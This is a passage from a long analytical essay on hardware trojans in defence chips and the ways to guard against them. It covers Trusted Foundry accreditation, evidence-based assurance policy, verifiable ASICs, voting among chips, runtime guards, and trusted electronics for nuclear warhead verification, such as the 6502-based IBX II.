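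A foundry employee who wanted to give one batch of monitor chips the wrong doping would have to change the settings at the doping step or take the batch off its normal route. Either change might stand out when the batch's records are compared with those of other batches, even if the employee had a valid clearance. Coleman's panel said that the Trusted Foundry approach relies on trusting humans, while quantifiable assurance relies on trusting data.

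### The GPS receiver trial

The department first tried the idea on a custom chip for military GPS receivers. The receivers use M-code, an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or fake, and the chip had to be small and use little power. According to Coleman, no accredited source offered a suitable manufacturing process, and neither the programme nor its vendors found a workable alternative design. The department's acquisition office refused requests to relax Instruction 5200.44. The programme then wrote its own analysis of how to use a commercial foundry safely, which the acquisition office approved as a pilot.

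US export rules were a second obstacle because they restrict foreign nationals' access to military designs. The programme left the military functions out of the chip and planned to add them after manufacture. In August 2019 the State Department clarified that an integrated circuit is not subject to the munitions list while all its defence-specific elements remain unprogrammed. The programme asked companies for bids that December, having taken more than two years to get access to the technology.

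Coleman's panel concluded from the experience that commercial foundries could meet defence requirements. This seems too strong, because the chip was still in design and verification in August 2023. The trial had shown that a programme could get permission to use a commercial foundry, but not yet that it could detect tampering by one. Leaving the military functions out helps keep them secret but protects the chip less, because a foundry that never sees the encryption could still damage the power supply or the signal-processing circuits.

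Vendors in the trial were also supposed to hand over all design information, but licences and confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing some important blocks. Government reviewers therefore could not fully rebuild the design and check it independently.

### What the Inspector General found in 2022

The DoD Office of Inspector General examined the planned move to quantifiable assurance between October 2020 and October 2021. The budget request for fiscal year 2022 included $243.2 million for secure design and for developing the method. The Inspector General found that the department had plans, designated laboratories and a source of funding, but lacked written guidance for programmes. Congress had ordered the department to set supply-chain security standards for microelectronics by 1 January 2021, so that they could apply to purchases from January 2023, but the department missed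 the deadline. The standards for custom chips, the revision of Instruction 5200.44 and a new instruction on quantifiable assurance were all unfinished. Officials blamed a late start in July 2020, the pandemic and staff turnover.

The department also had too few people to do the checking. The Joint Federated Assurance Center's charter dated from 2015, and its operating plan gave the official in charge of microelectronics no authority to decide whose chips the laboratories should examine first. The NSA was meant to share leadership of the effort and analyse the threats, but in April 2021 it declined, saying it could not expand its capacity in time. Threat analysis is the first of the method's three parts, so the other two lacked a firm starting point.

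The department accepted both of the Inspector General's recommendations but objected to how the evaluation described the transition. A deputy under secretary wrote in April 2022 that nobody could plan a transition until the new method had been shown to provide the required protection. The research office said it had never meant quantifiable assurance to replace accreditation, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one countermeasure within the new method. The Inspector General replied that the same office had promised in documents to replace "outdated security protocols" and had described the trusted approach as being phased out. The evaluation did not compare how well the two methods protect chips.

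The congressional committee that asked for Coleman's review worried that a demand for proof would be an "insurmountable hurdle", since it is hard to prove that any security system works. Accreditation had become compulsory without such proof. But it was reasonable for the department to want some evidence before changing how it protected important systems.

### What the 2023 panel concluded

The panel called the choice between the two approaches a "false dichotomy". In its view, the Trusted Foundry system mainly protects secrets, quantifiable assurance mainly detects tampering, and the most demanding programmes need both. It recommended starting with an ordinary commercial process and adding whatever protection each programme requires. An office laptop might need no extra protection. For the highest level of integrity, independent experts would verify the design before manufacture and a government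 laboratory would physically examine the finished chip.

The panel also rejected the name "quantifiable assurance", because it held that nobody can quantify assurance and that reviewers can only weigh evidence and arguments. It suggested "assurance cases", documents that make a claim about a chip and set out the reasoning, evidence and assumptions behind the claim.

Its most surprising judgement concerned where the danger lies. Coleman gives ratings for a deliberate change to a custom chip at each stage, assuming the protections available in 2023:

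| Stage | Likelihood | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High |
| Verification of the design | Medium | Medium to high |
| Mask making | Low | Medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High | High |
| Testing the finished chip | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High |

The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip in a modern factory without detection. It advised the department not to prioritize mask and wafer security for new spending, although past efforts had concentrated on those stages. The Defense Science Board had been much more worried in 2005.

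These ratings are expert judgements, informed partly by classified briefings, so outsiders cannot check all the reasoning. They are consistent with the A2 experiment, because Yang and colleagues did not have to get past a foundry's internal controls. Those controls may well stop a lone employee, but they offer less protection if the foundry's management, or a government with power over it, is behind the attack.

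The panel limited its review to digital custom chips made with the newest kinds of transistors. It recommended further study of analog and mixed analog-digital chips, chips made with older processes, and off-the-shelf parts. A radiation monitor might consist almost entirely of such components, so the reassuring rating for wafer fabrication may not apply to it.

The panel got more direct evidence on quantifiable assurance from Microsoft's pilot, Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes. Design teams from BAE Systems and Raytheon produced three chips, two on an Intel process and one at GlobalFoundries. The design companies and foundries already recorded all the data the pilot asked for except the country of origin. The pilot uncovered inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. However, companies reported the data by hand in different formats and were reluctant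 to share proprietary information. Reviewers usually checked one type of record at a time, though the panel expected that comparing several would reveal more. The reviewers also treated every threat as equally likely and equally harmful.

The manufacturing part of the assessment was still under way when the panel reported. Two "red teams", which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, briefed the panel, one from Battelle and one from MITRE. Coleman gives no figure for how often the checks would catch a real alteration. The pilot is therefore good evidence that companies can supply the data, but much weaker evidence that the data would reveal a trojan.

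Coleman presents the conclusions as a consensus and records no dissent. The Navy's acquisition branch declined to take part, and she does not say why, although Navy laboratories had members on the panel. Microsoft and Intel, which both had an interest in the pilot, also had members on the panel.

The clearest disagreement is between the panel and the accreditation programme. The Defense Microelectronics Activity states that trusted sources prevent tampering. The panel found that the Trusted Foundry system relies on good commercial practice to protect a chip's integrity, but does not verify it. Two months later, Chesebrough told a defence conference that an accredited chain of custody does assure integrity. Neither side cites test results from deliberately altered chips.

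### What Instruction 5200.50 adopts

Almost two years after the panel reported, the department issued Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), which took effect on 27 June. The instruction uses the term "evidence-based assurance", defined as justified confidence reached by a logical evaluation of evidence supported by data. This is close to what the panel proposed, though the word "quantifiable" does not appear in the instruction.

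Military services and agencies must buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available", in line with Instruction 5200.44. For chips in general, they may use one or more of three routes: accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, or another risk-based method approved by the head of the service or agency. The last two routes officially allow purchases for which the GPS programme had needed special approval.

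Accreditation remains the default for custom chips, but under the instruction's definitions, a supplier's accreditation is one piece of evidence about a chip. The instruction describes accredited suppliers as companies found trustworthy through "evidence-based assurance" of their people and processes. It lists the use of such a supplier as one of five kinds of evidence to consider. The other four are plans for handling licensed design blocks, the chip's security features, test and verification results, and precautions against counterfeits.

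The instruction does not specify how much evidence is enough. Its list omits the foundry records central to quantifiable assurance, such as processing delays and differences between batches, though it allows for other factors. Yet it requires "trusted microelectronics" to be free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or by accident. Coleman's panel had asked only for freedom from known vulnerabilities, which a reviewer has a better chance of establishing. A programme could follow every procedure in the instruction and still be unable to show that its chips meet the definition.

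### Changes in 2026

Both approaches advanced in 2026. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in August the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and best practices for "Level of Assurance 1", the level of protection that the Microsoft pilot had tried out. The NSA had declined to help lead the work five years earlier, but it was now supplying some of the guidance that the Inspector General had found missing.

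Accrediting suppliers under Instruction 5200.44 also remains a goal in the Defense Microelectronics Activity's *DMEA Mission & Strategic Plan*, which runs to October 2026. The government was also paying to maintain domestic production. In July, Jamison (2026) reported in *BAE Systems Lands DOW Funding for Radiation-Hardened Chip Production* a $16 million award to BAE Systems for chips that can withstand radiation. It was one of five awards, totalling $102.6 million, under a law that supports defence industries.

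Other measures focused on a part's country of origin. From January 2027, a law will restrict the department's purchases of circuit boards from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. On 2 July the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, set out how it might apply the ban. Mondaq's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition And Commercial Exemptions* (2026) explains that any final rule would also put into effect the supply-chain standards that Congress had wanted by January 2021. The department would base waivers on an "Independent Hardware Assurance Framework" drawn from three international standards. The proposal exempts many commercial products, but the limits of that exemption remain unclear.

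An executive order of 20 July required the department to map its supply chains in more detail and investigate its suppliers more thoroughly. Most of these requirements will not bind contractors until the department writes rules or contract terms, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order On Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* (2026). Knowing a part's origin would help the department avoid hostile suppliers, but would not reveal tampering by an employee of a friendly one.

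### Insiders and off-the-shelf parts

Accreditation makes it harder for a hostile person to get a job at a foundry and makes sabotage easier to investigate afterwards. It does not rule out sabotage by someone who passed the checks. The attacker that Dorschel and colleagues describe needs only access to the layout file, and some accredited employees must have that access to do their work. A custody log can record that an authorised engineer opened the file, but the entry would look the same if nothing were wrong. Coleman writes that it is reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff have not subverted production.

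Chesebrough says that trusted suppliers reduce the threat of compromise during design, manufacture, testing and distribution. This is plausible, since audits and process controls add to the protection from clearances, but the talk includes no measurements of the reduction.

A larger gap is that the accreditation rule covers only custom chips, while most of the chips in US military systems are off-the-shelf parts. Coleman describes custom chips as a last resort. By 2023 the department had extended quantifiable assurance to field-programmable gate arrays, chips that the customer configures after manufacture, but not to other off-the-shelf parts. The department has no influence over how companies design those parts and might have difficulty obtaining their production records.

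Buying ordinary commercial chips offers some protection, because the manufacturer may not know which ones will end up in a missile or a radiation monitor. An attacker at the manufacturer would have to either alter chips sold to everyone, which increases the chance of discovery, or find out which shipment was going to the target. Identifying the shipment is easier if an instrument maker places a recognisable order or if the attacker works for a distributor.

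### How much a clean record proves

A clean set of process records is reassuring only if the checks would probably have exposed an alteration. Suppose a fraction p of batches contains a trojan, and the checks catch a fraction d of those. If the checks never raise a false alarm, the chance that a batch contains a trojan after passing is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a batch has a 1% chance of having been altered and the checks catch 90% of altered batches, a pass lowers the risk to about 0.1%. If the checks catch only 10%, a pass lowers it to just 0.9%, even though the paperwork could look the same.

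Nobody has published reliable values for p or d for defence chips. Whether anyone is planting trojans, which determines p, is disputed, and d depends on tests and imaging whose results vary greatly with the type of trojan. Research on d is more practical because examiners can insert trojans into trial chips and count how many the reviewers find. Until examiners run similar trials on process records, any numerical risk estimate will mostly reflect its assumptions.

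Some attacks would also leave little trace in these records. If someone adds an A2 trigger to the layout file before the mask maker receives it, the foundry will process every wafer normally. No batch will be late or look different from the others, so comparing the batches' records would not reveal the change.

The method also depends on honest records from the foundry. A large commercial foundry has a strong reason to supply them, since it would lose customers if they caught it cheating. An inspector who receives an instrument from the party under inspection has less assurance that the records are honest, because that party may have chosen the chip maker and may also supply the records.

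## Using an untrusted chip and checking its work

Accreditation and process records give a buyer reasons to believe that a chip is sound before anyone switches it on. The buyer can instead accept that the chip may contain a trojan and catch its errors while it runs. This makes sense only if checking the work is easier than doing all of it on trusted hardware, and it protects only against errors that the checker can detect.

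### Proving each result to a trusted chip

A buyer may trust a foundry that makes only old, slow chips. For this situation, Riad Wahby and co-authors proposed "verifiable ASICs" in 2016 (an ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose). A fast chip from an untrusted foundry, the prover, does the computation and returns the result with a proof. A slow chip from the trusted foundry, the verifier, checks the proof and rejects the result if the check fails. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) describes an improved system, Giraffe, and includes overhead that the analysis of the 2016 system, Zebra, left out.

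The designers first express the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, with each layer using only results from the layer before. All the numbers are whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so they wrap around to 0 after p − 1. The verifier checks the result without repeating the calculation. It picks a random test for the output, and a protocol turns the prover's claim about the last layer into a claim about the layer before. This continues back to a claim about the inputs, which the verifier can check directly because it has them.

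Each step back uses the "sum-check" protocol, which lets the verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. As a small example, take the function

g(x, y) = 3 + 2x + xy

and suppose the prover claims that its four values, with x and y each set to 0 or 1, add up to 17. (The values are 3, 3, 5 and 6.) The prover combines the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result as a function of x alone, 6 + 5x. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1 and gets 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed. It then picks a random x, say 4, where the function equals 26. The prover sends g(4, y), which is 11 + 4y, and the verifier confirms that 11 + 15 = 26. Finally the verifier picks a random y, say 7, which gives 39, and calculates g(4, 7) itself. It is also 39.

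If the prover had claimed 18, it would have needed a different function of x, such as 6 + 6x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false function agrees with the true one at no more than one value of x. Unless the verifier happens to pick that value, the error carries over into the next round, where it again goes undetected only by chance. This example adds only four numbers, but the sums in Giraffe are much longer. For 1,024 copies of a circuit with 256 operations per layer, each layer's sum has about 67 million terms, and the protocol takes 26 rounds.

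If the result is correct and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier always accepts. If the result is wrong, the chance that the verifier accepts it is less than

(⌈log₂ Y⌉ + 6d log₂(GN)) / p

where Y is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations per layer in each copy, and N the number of copies. With 20 layers, the sizes above and the prime 2^61 − 1, which Wahby and colleagues use in their main cost comparison, this comes to about 1 in 10^15. The bound holds whatever the foundry did to the prover chip, so it covers A2, dopant trojans and attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

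But the check guarantees only that the output follows from the input, so it cannot detect a false input from a sensor. A trojan can still make the prover stop working, or leak secrets through its power use as the S-box trojan does. The prover must also be unable to predict the verifier's random choices. A verifier with the weakened random number generator from the doping experiment might accept false results, so the trusted foundry has to make the generator too. The verifier checks the computation that its designers specified, so it would not catch a trojan in the original code.

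### When a proof is cheaper than doing the work

Wahby and colleagues write that even the best general-purpose proof systems typically multiply the prover's work by at least 10 million. Giraffe handles a narrower class of computations and reduces the factor to about ten for large batches. The verifier also has setup work, roughly proportional to running one copy of the computation, which it can spread over all the copies in a batch. Zebra had avoided this work through what the 2017 paper calls a "preposterous assumption about daily delivery of hard drives". The verifier has to read every input and output, so a proof saves no work on a computation that does little with each input.

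Ignoring constant factors, direct execution takes d × G × N steps, while the verifier takes about dG + d log₂N + NG. For the example above, that is 5.2 million steps against 270,000, roughly a twentyfold reduction, though the constant factors offset much of it.

Wahby and colleagues compared a 350 nm trusted chip working alone with the same kind of chip checking a 7 nm untrusted one. The pair used less energy once the batch contained about 30 copies, or about 40 for very narrow circuits and 20 for wide ones. The trusted verifier used nearly all of the pair's energy, and the untrusted prover used at most a few percent. At a given speed, the pair could cost more to manufacture even when it used less energy.

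These are estimates from simulations and models, because Wahby and colleagues did not manufacture the chips. The energy figures for running the protocol count only additions and multiplications. The team expected the control circuits to add a negligible amount but had not confirmed this.

The advantage also depends on the untrusted foundry being far more advanced than the trusted one. The trusted processes in the study ranged from 130 to 500 nm. The method suits a country whose only trusted factory makes 350 nm chips, but a US defence programme that can order accredited 12 nm chips would probably gain little from it.

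Giraffe works best on computations that repeat the same steps on many different inputs and contain many multiplications, which are resource-intensive for the trusted chip to do itself. Wahby and colleagues applied it to an encryption calculation and to matching images. They also wrote software that extends the range of computations Giraffe can handle. The software can cut a program into pieces and send the prover only those worth outsourcing. It can also divide a long loop into sections that run side by side, with the prover supplying the intermediate values and the verifier checking that the sections join up.

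Many measuring instruments do so little calculation that it makes sense to run everything on a slow trusted chip, if both parties can agree on one. For example, a radiation monitor that counts pulses and compares the total with a limit doesn't need an untrusted chip, because a trusted 350 nm chip can easily do the whole job. An instrument that compared thousands of detailed energy spectra with stored references might be a better candidate for using an untrusted chip and checking its work.

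### Voting among chips from different makers

Comparing several untrusted chips is a simpler check, and it works for any computation. Suppose the monitor contains chips from makers A, B and C. All three receive the same pulses, and each produces an alarm bit. A small circuit, the voter, outputs the value that at least two of them share:

alarm = (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

If radiation is dangerous and a trojan holds A's bit at 0, the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, and the alarm still sounds. The disagreement also shows the user which chip to examine. But if makers A and B collude, the inputs are 0, 0 and 1, and the alarm stays silent. The chip that disagrees is now the one without a trojan, and the user may well replace it as faulty. Outvoting f colluding makers takes 2f + 1 chips, so outvoting two takes five.

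The benefit of voting depends on whether the chips are really independent. If each has a separate probability q of containing a trojan that acts at the critical moment, the probability that at least two do is

3q² − 2q³

For q = 1%, this is about 0.03%, a large improvement. However, companies without factories often share foundries and license the same processor cores. If there is a 0.5% chance that all three chips contain the same corrupted block, the overall risk is at least 0.5%, however well the voter works. Three different brand names are therefore weak evidence that the chips are independent. The user would have to find out who designed the blocks, who made the masks and which factory processed the wafers.

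The user can also use a stricter rule, accepting a reading only when all three chips agree. All three makers would then have to collude to pass off a false reading, but a single bad chip could disable the instrument. That might suit a host at a nuclear site who prefers no reading to an accurate one.

Honest chips that output numbers rather than single bits may still differ slightly, for instance because each has its own converter, so the voter can take the middle value. If two honest chips read 1,002 and 1,006, the middle value will be within that range whatever the third chip reports. Voting does not protect secrecy, since any one of the three chips could leak what it processes.

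### Dividing manufacture between two foundries

Split manufacturing, in which a trusted foundry adds wiring that an untrusted one leaves out, is meant to keep an attacker from knowing what to alter. A chip's transistors lie under several layers of metal wiring. The lowest layers contain fine, short wires between neighbouring cells, and the upper layers contain thicker wires that cross the chip. The trusted foundry usually adds only the upper layers. It may be able to use older equipment for these, because thick wires are easier to make. The untrusted foundry receives thousands of cells but is not told how they connect, so it should be unable to tell which wire carries the alarm bit.

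If the missing layers join 20 outputs to 20 inputs in pairs, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible arrangements. But design software places connected cells close together to keep wires short, so an attacker can start with the nearest pairs. Earlier researchers reconstructed most of the missing wires this way, and Yang and colleagues used some of the same knowledge to find the wire and the flip-flop for their attack.

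The usual split also leaves A2's target, the flip-flop, with the untrusted foundry. The trigger needs only the lowest metal layer for its internal wiring, so an attacker could build it below most splits. A designer could move some flip-flops to the trusted side, but Yang and colleagues consider the defence "already prohibitively expensive" even without this change. Moving all the wiring to the trusted foundry would remove much of the reason for using two, because that foundry would need equipment for very fine wires.

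Their doubts are based on argument, since they did not attack a split chip. Split manufacturing might still delay an attacker who has only a few days with the layout file. But it does not check the finished chip's results, so a trojan that gets past it can operate undetected.

### A guard that counts switching

In *R2D2*, Hou, He and colleagues built the kind of runtime monitor that Yang and colleagues prefer as a defence. It is designed to detect the rapid switching that charges A2's capacitor. One counter times a window in clock cycles, and another counts how often a chosen wire switches during that window. If the count reaches a threshold, the monitor interrupts the processor. Software with full privileges sets the window and threshold after manufacture, so an attacker cannot learn them from the layout.

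The team put the guard and an A2-like trojan into their own ARM-compatible processor. The trojan's trigger monitored a status bit that had no function in this processor, and its payload changed a stored number. In simulation, a program triggered the trojan by switching the bit back and forth 180 times. When the guard was set to allow fewer than 64 changes in 256 clock cycles, it raised the alarm first and the trojan did not fire.

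The margin was narrower than it appears from these numbers. At the processor's 150 MHz, 256 cycles last 1.7 microseconds. In that time, a wire that switches at 20 MHz rises about 34 times and falls about 34 times, so the guard reaches 64 only if it counts both. A program that switched the bit about 10% more slowly would not set it off.

A larger problem is that the original A2 triggers needed only about 7 and 13 switches, so a guard with a threshold of 64 would respond too late. The user could set a much lower threshold for a wire that normally never switches, but this would be harder for busier wires. In the speech-recognition program that Hou and colleagues ran, three status bits changed at rates of up to nearly 5%. If that means 5% of clock cycles, such a bit would change about 13 times in an average window, and a threshold low enough to catch A2 could cause false alarms. Hou and colleagues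 do not give a false-alarm rate.

The guard also has to monitor the right wire. Hou and colleagues list many wires an attacker could use, including other status bits, the signal that switches on branch prediction, and signals for rarely used instructions. One guard occupies 2,225 µm² on a chip of about 60 mm², so a thousand would occupy nearly 4% of the chip. That may be acceptable, but their test covered only one trojan on one guarded wire. They had the chip made in a 130 nm process and write that both circuits worked, but the results they show are from simulation.

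A foundry that can add a trojan can also disable the guard. Hou and colleagues' design software scattered the guard's gates across the processor, which makes them harder to find. But the alarm line stays at 1 when there is no alarm, so the foundry could silence it with a doping change that permanently fixes a gate's output at 1. The owner could discover this by deliberately switching the guarded bit and checking for the alarm, unless the foundry had anticipated that test.

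### Error-correcting codes as a guard

*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (Palumbo and Salvador, 2025) describes a module that sits between memory and a processor and checks the instructions the processor receives. The processor uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. When the owner installs a program, the module uses Hamming codes to calculate a few check bits for each instruction and stores them by address. Each time the processor fetches an instruction, the module recalculates the check bits and raises a warning if they differ from the stored ones. Engineers normally use Hamming codes to find and correct accidental errors in memory.

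Different instructions can share the same check bits. Six bits have 64 possible values, so a random wrong instruction should match about once in 64 tries, or 1.6% of the time. The version with six check bits per instruction came close to this rate, missing an average of 1.5% in one set of tests and 1.7% in another. A version with two groups of five bits should have missed about 0.1% but missed about 3%, the rate expected from one group alone. Palumbo and Salvador attribute this to similarities between the two halves of the data. Their final design combines the six-bit code with four groups of four bits.

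They tested the guard on a programmable chip, using five ordinary programs and 10,000 randomly generated trojan activations. They claim it detected 100% of the attacks, but their results table shows that the final design missed between 0.01% and 0.44% of altered instructions, depending on the program. The average was 0.166%, or about 17 in 10,000. They report no misses when the trojan fetched instructions from outside the program's part of memory. Even zero misses in 10,000 random trials would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.03%.

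The random trials are also weak evidence about an attacker who chooses the instruction. The final design stores 22 check bits for each 32-bit instruction, so on average 2^10, or 1,024, possible instruction words share each pattern of check bits. The codes are public and the attacker in this study knows the hardware, so the attacker could look for a harmful instruction among those that match the stored check bits, although most of them may be useless.

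More importantly, many trojans would not change the fetched instructions. The XOR gate on the monitor's alarm wire would flip the alarm while the processor ran the right program, and a payload in the amplifier or the display would also leave the program unchanged. Palumbo and Salvador acknowledge that a trojan could defeat the guard by fetching a legitimate instruction at the wrong time, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to catch every attack of that kind. They say such a trojan could halt or crash the system. In a radiation monitor the result could be worse, because the trojan could skip the comparison with the limit, leaving an instrument that appears to work but never raises the alarm.

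A detection rate is the proportion of the researchers' own attacks that were detected, and a real attacker can use an attack that they did not generate. The proof system avoids this problem because its bound covers every wrong output, whatever caused it.

### What the user still has to trust

Each scheme moves trust to another component or company. Verifiable ASICs move it to the verifier chip, its foundry, and the software that generates the design. When Wahby and colleagues compared manufacturing costs, they gave the verifier the same area as a trusted chip that did the whole computation alone. The scheme improved energy use and speed, but an inspector would still have as much trusted silicon to examine.

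A voter for one alarm bit needs only five two-input gates, so an inspector could build it from separate parts and test all eight input combinations. The makers' independence is harder to trust, because it depends on ownership, contracts and shared suppliers, which no test of the voter can reveal. Split manufacturing relies on the second foundry, which adds the upper wiring and joins the parts.

The on-chip guards need the most trust relative to what they check, because the same foundry makes the guard and the processor. Palumbo and Salvador assume that both the foundry and the design team are honest and that the trojan came from the supplier of a licensed block. Their guard may be useful to a company that buys such blocks, but it offers much less to an inspector if the host chose the foundry.

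## Measuring instruments for two parties who distrust each other

In the early 2000s, Russian nuclear inspectors visited the United States to confirm that weapon components were real. Their hosts would not let them examine the components and showed them the green light on a radiation detector instead. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. The story comes from Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who has since built detectors meant to answer this objection.

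It was a fair objection. The Americans owned the components, built the detector and controlled the building, so they could have wired the light to come on regardless of what the detector measured. The two sides could not check the processor's work with a trusted chip, because there was no chip they both trusted.

Future treaties may limit all of a country's warheads, including those in storage. Inspectors would then need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, since the owner could otherwise dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Warheads contain radioactive material that emits gamma rays, and a detector can sort these by energy into a spectrum. The spectrum depends on which isotopes are present, the amount of each, and how the parts fit together. An inspector could use it to recognise a warhead, but also to work out its design. Showing the spectrum to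 an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons could also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The usual answer is an information barrier, a measuring system that processes the secret data internally and shows only a pass or fail result. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues point out in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that a barrier hiding the host's secrets also hides whatever might have convinced the inspector.

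The two main kinds of barrier are attribute systems and template systems. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object's spectrum with one from a reference warhead. Template systems can use simpler detectors and take minutes rather than hours, but someone has to store the secret template, and the inspector has to believe that the reference warhead was real. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, suggest taking the reference warhead at random from a missile or other delivery system while the inspector watches.

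### Certification and authentication

In certification, the host checks the instrument for any way that secrets could leak out, including during a malfunction. In authentication, the inspector checks it for hidden switches and anything else that could make the displayed result differ from the measurement. Tolk (2007), in a talk to a Norwegian study group, defined authentication as verifying that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises the results.

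Each check is fairly straightforward on its own, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the two conflict because each party wants to be the last to handle the instrument. The host has to worry about a hidden transmitter if the inspector has it last, and the inspector has to worry about a hidden switch if the host does. Once the instrument has measured a warhead, it may contain secret data, so the host has good reason never to let the inspector open it.

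The US-Russian treaty New START mostly avoided this conflict by measuring very little. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the treaty's rules, which were in force at the time. An inspecting country that brought its own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. The equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated it largely by checking that it responded to a test source, which would not reveal a trojan that waits for a trigger.

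Vavrek and colleagues propose a more demanding test. Before handing over the instrument, the inspector runs it with a secret list of random settings for the detector's voltage, its gain, the system clock and so on, and records a spectrum for each. When the instrument comes back, the inspector repeats the list and compares the results. Because radioactive decay is random, two spectra from an honest instrument never match exactly. The comparison therefore divides the squared difference in each of 1,024 energy channels by the variation to expect from chance, and takes the average:

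χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here p and p′ are a channel's counts before and after. The result is close to 1 if the two spectra differ only by chance and much larger if something has changed.

The team tried this on a sodium-iodide detector with two kinds of software tampering, and the test detected both. In one, the software duplicated 10% of the gamma rays during the hour of the scheduled inspection, so that a host could remove 10% of a weapon's nuclear material unnoticed. The inspector's list included different clock times, so the test could set off this trigger. It would probably miss a trigger that depended on something the inspector had not thought to vary. The basic version of the test also requires the host to return an instrument that has just measured a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues still describe authentication as an open problem.

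### Thirty years of prototypes

Researchers have been building information barriers since the late 1980s, and most of them named simplicity as a goal. Kütt and Glaser compare the processors they chose:

| System | Method | Processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Attribute | Intel 186 and a programmable chip | 6–25 MHz |
| AMS/IB | Attribute | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz |
| TRIS | Template | 586 | Not given |
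| UK-Norway | Attribute | Atmel ATmega2560 | 16 MHz |
| IBX | Template | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz |
| IBX II | Template | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz |

CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, ran its own software without a general-purpose operating system. AMS/IB, which US researchers built for talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, measured six attributes and needed five computers. Its successor needed only one, but that computer ran Windows XP Embedded. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, puts two computers in a tamper-proof enclosure, though early versions relied on a commercial pulse analyser outside it.

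The UK-Norway device was the first that a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state developed together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes it as a cheap, battery-powered unit that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold. The team tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. They wrote its software in the programming language Ada and again in assembly code to find out which version was easier to authenticate. They call the device a research tool and acknowledge that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection.

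Glaser's group built its first barrier, IBX, around a $260 circuit board called the Red Pitaya. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser put the cost of the whole device at $700. They measured a cobalt-60 source 50 times, then measured it another 50 times beside a weak caesium-137 source, which raised the count rate by about 7%. One-minute measurements were enough to reliably distinguish the cobalt alone from the two sources together. The Red Pitaya's maker had advertised "open instruments for everyone" but had not published the whole hardware design, so neither party to a treaty could have checked the board against its plans.

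Kütt and Glaser write that no prototype has satisfied both the host, who must be willing to let it measure secret objects, and the inspector, who must have high confidence in the result, which may require access to the equipment afterwards. The closest precedent is a US barrier that officials approved for use on a secret object in front of Russian visitors, but Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the visitors could not authenticate it. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Many prototypes contained commercial parts with unpublished designs and built-in software, and nobody could show that these parts had no hidden switches.

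Electronics are probably only part of the explanation. In a 2010 exercise at the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment, British staff played the hosts and Norwegian experts the inspectors. A presentation by the UK government (2012) records that the hosts insisted on supplying and operating the instrument, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. For security reasons, they would not give the inspectors plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. The inspectors could not rule out that something in the surroundings would fool the detector, a problem that a fully trustworthy processor would not have solved, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

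### The argument from old electronics

Kütt and Glaser's solution was to use a processor from the 1970s, the MOS 6502, which has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Their device, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer with two extra circuit cards and a radiation detector.

They give two reasons to trust the 6502. The chip is so limited that there is little room to hide a complicated backdoor or the software to exploit one. It is also implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s planted a weakness that would defeat an instrument nobody had yet imagined, and that has gone unnoticed since. An attacker at the foundry needs to know which signal to alter, as the A2 attack showed, and the chip's makers could not have known that a particular byte would hold the result of a warhead inspection.

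The 6502 is also unusually well documented, even though its original design files are not available. Enthusiasts have photographed the silicon at high resolution, reconstructed the complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think no other microprocessor may be better understood at this level. Its current manufacturer estimates that there could be as many as ten billion worldwide, so a buyer can find one almost anywhere.

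### How IBX II compares two objects

A gamma ray that strikes the sodium-iodide crystal produces a flash of light, which a photomultiplier turns into a voltage pulse. The more energy the gamma ray deposits, the higher the pulse. One card supplies the photomultiplier with high voltage, and the other contains the analog front end and the converter. The 6502 reads each pulse's height as a value from 0 to 255 and adds one to the count for that channel.

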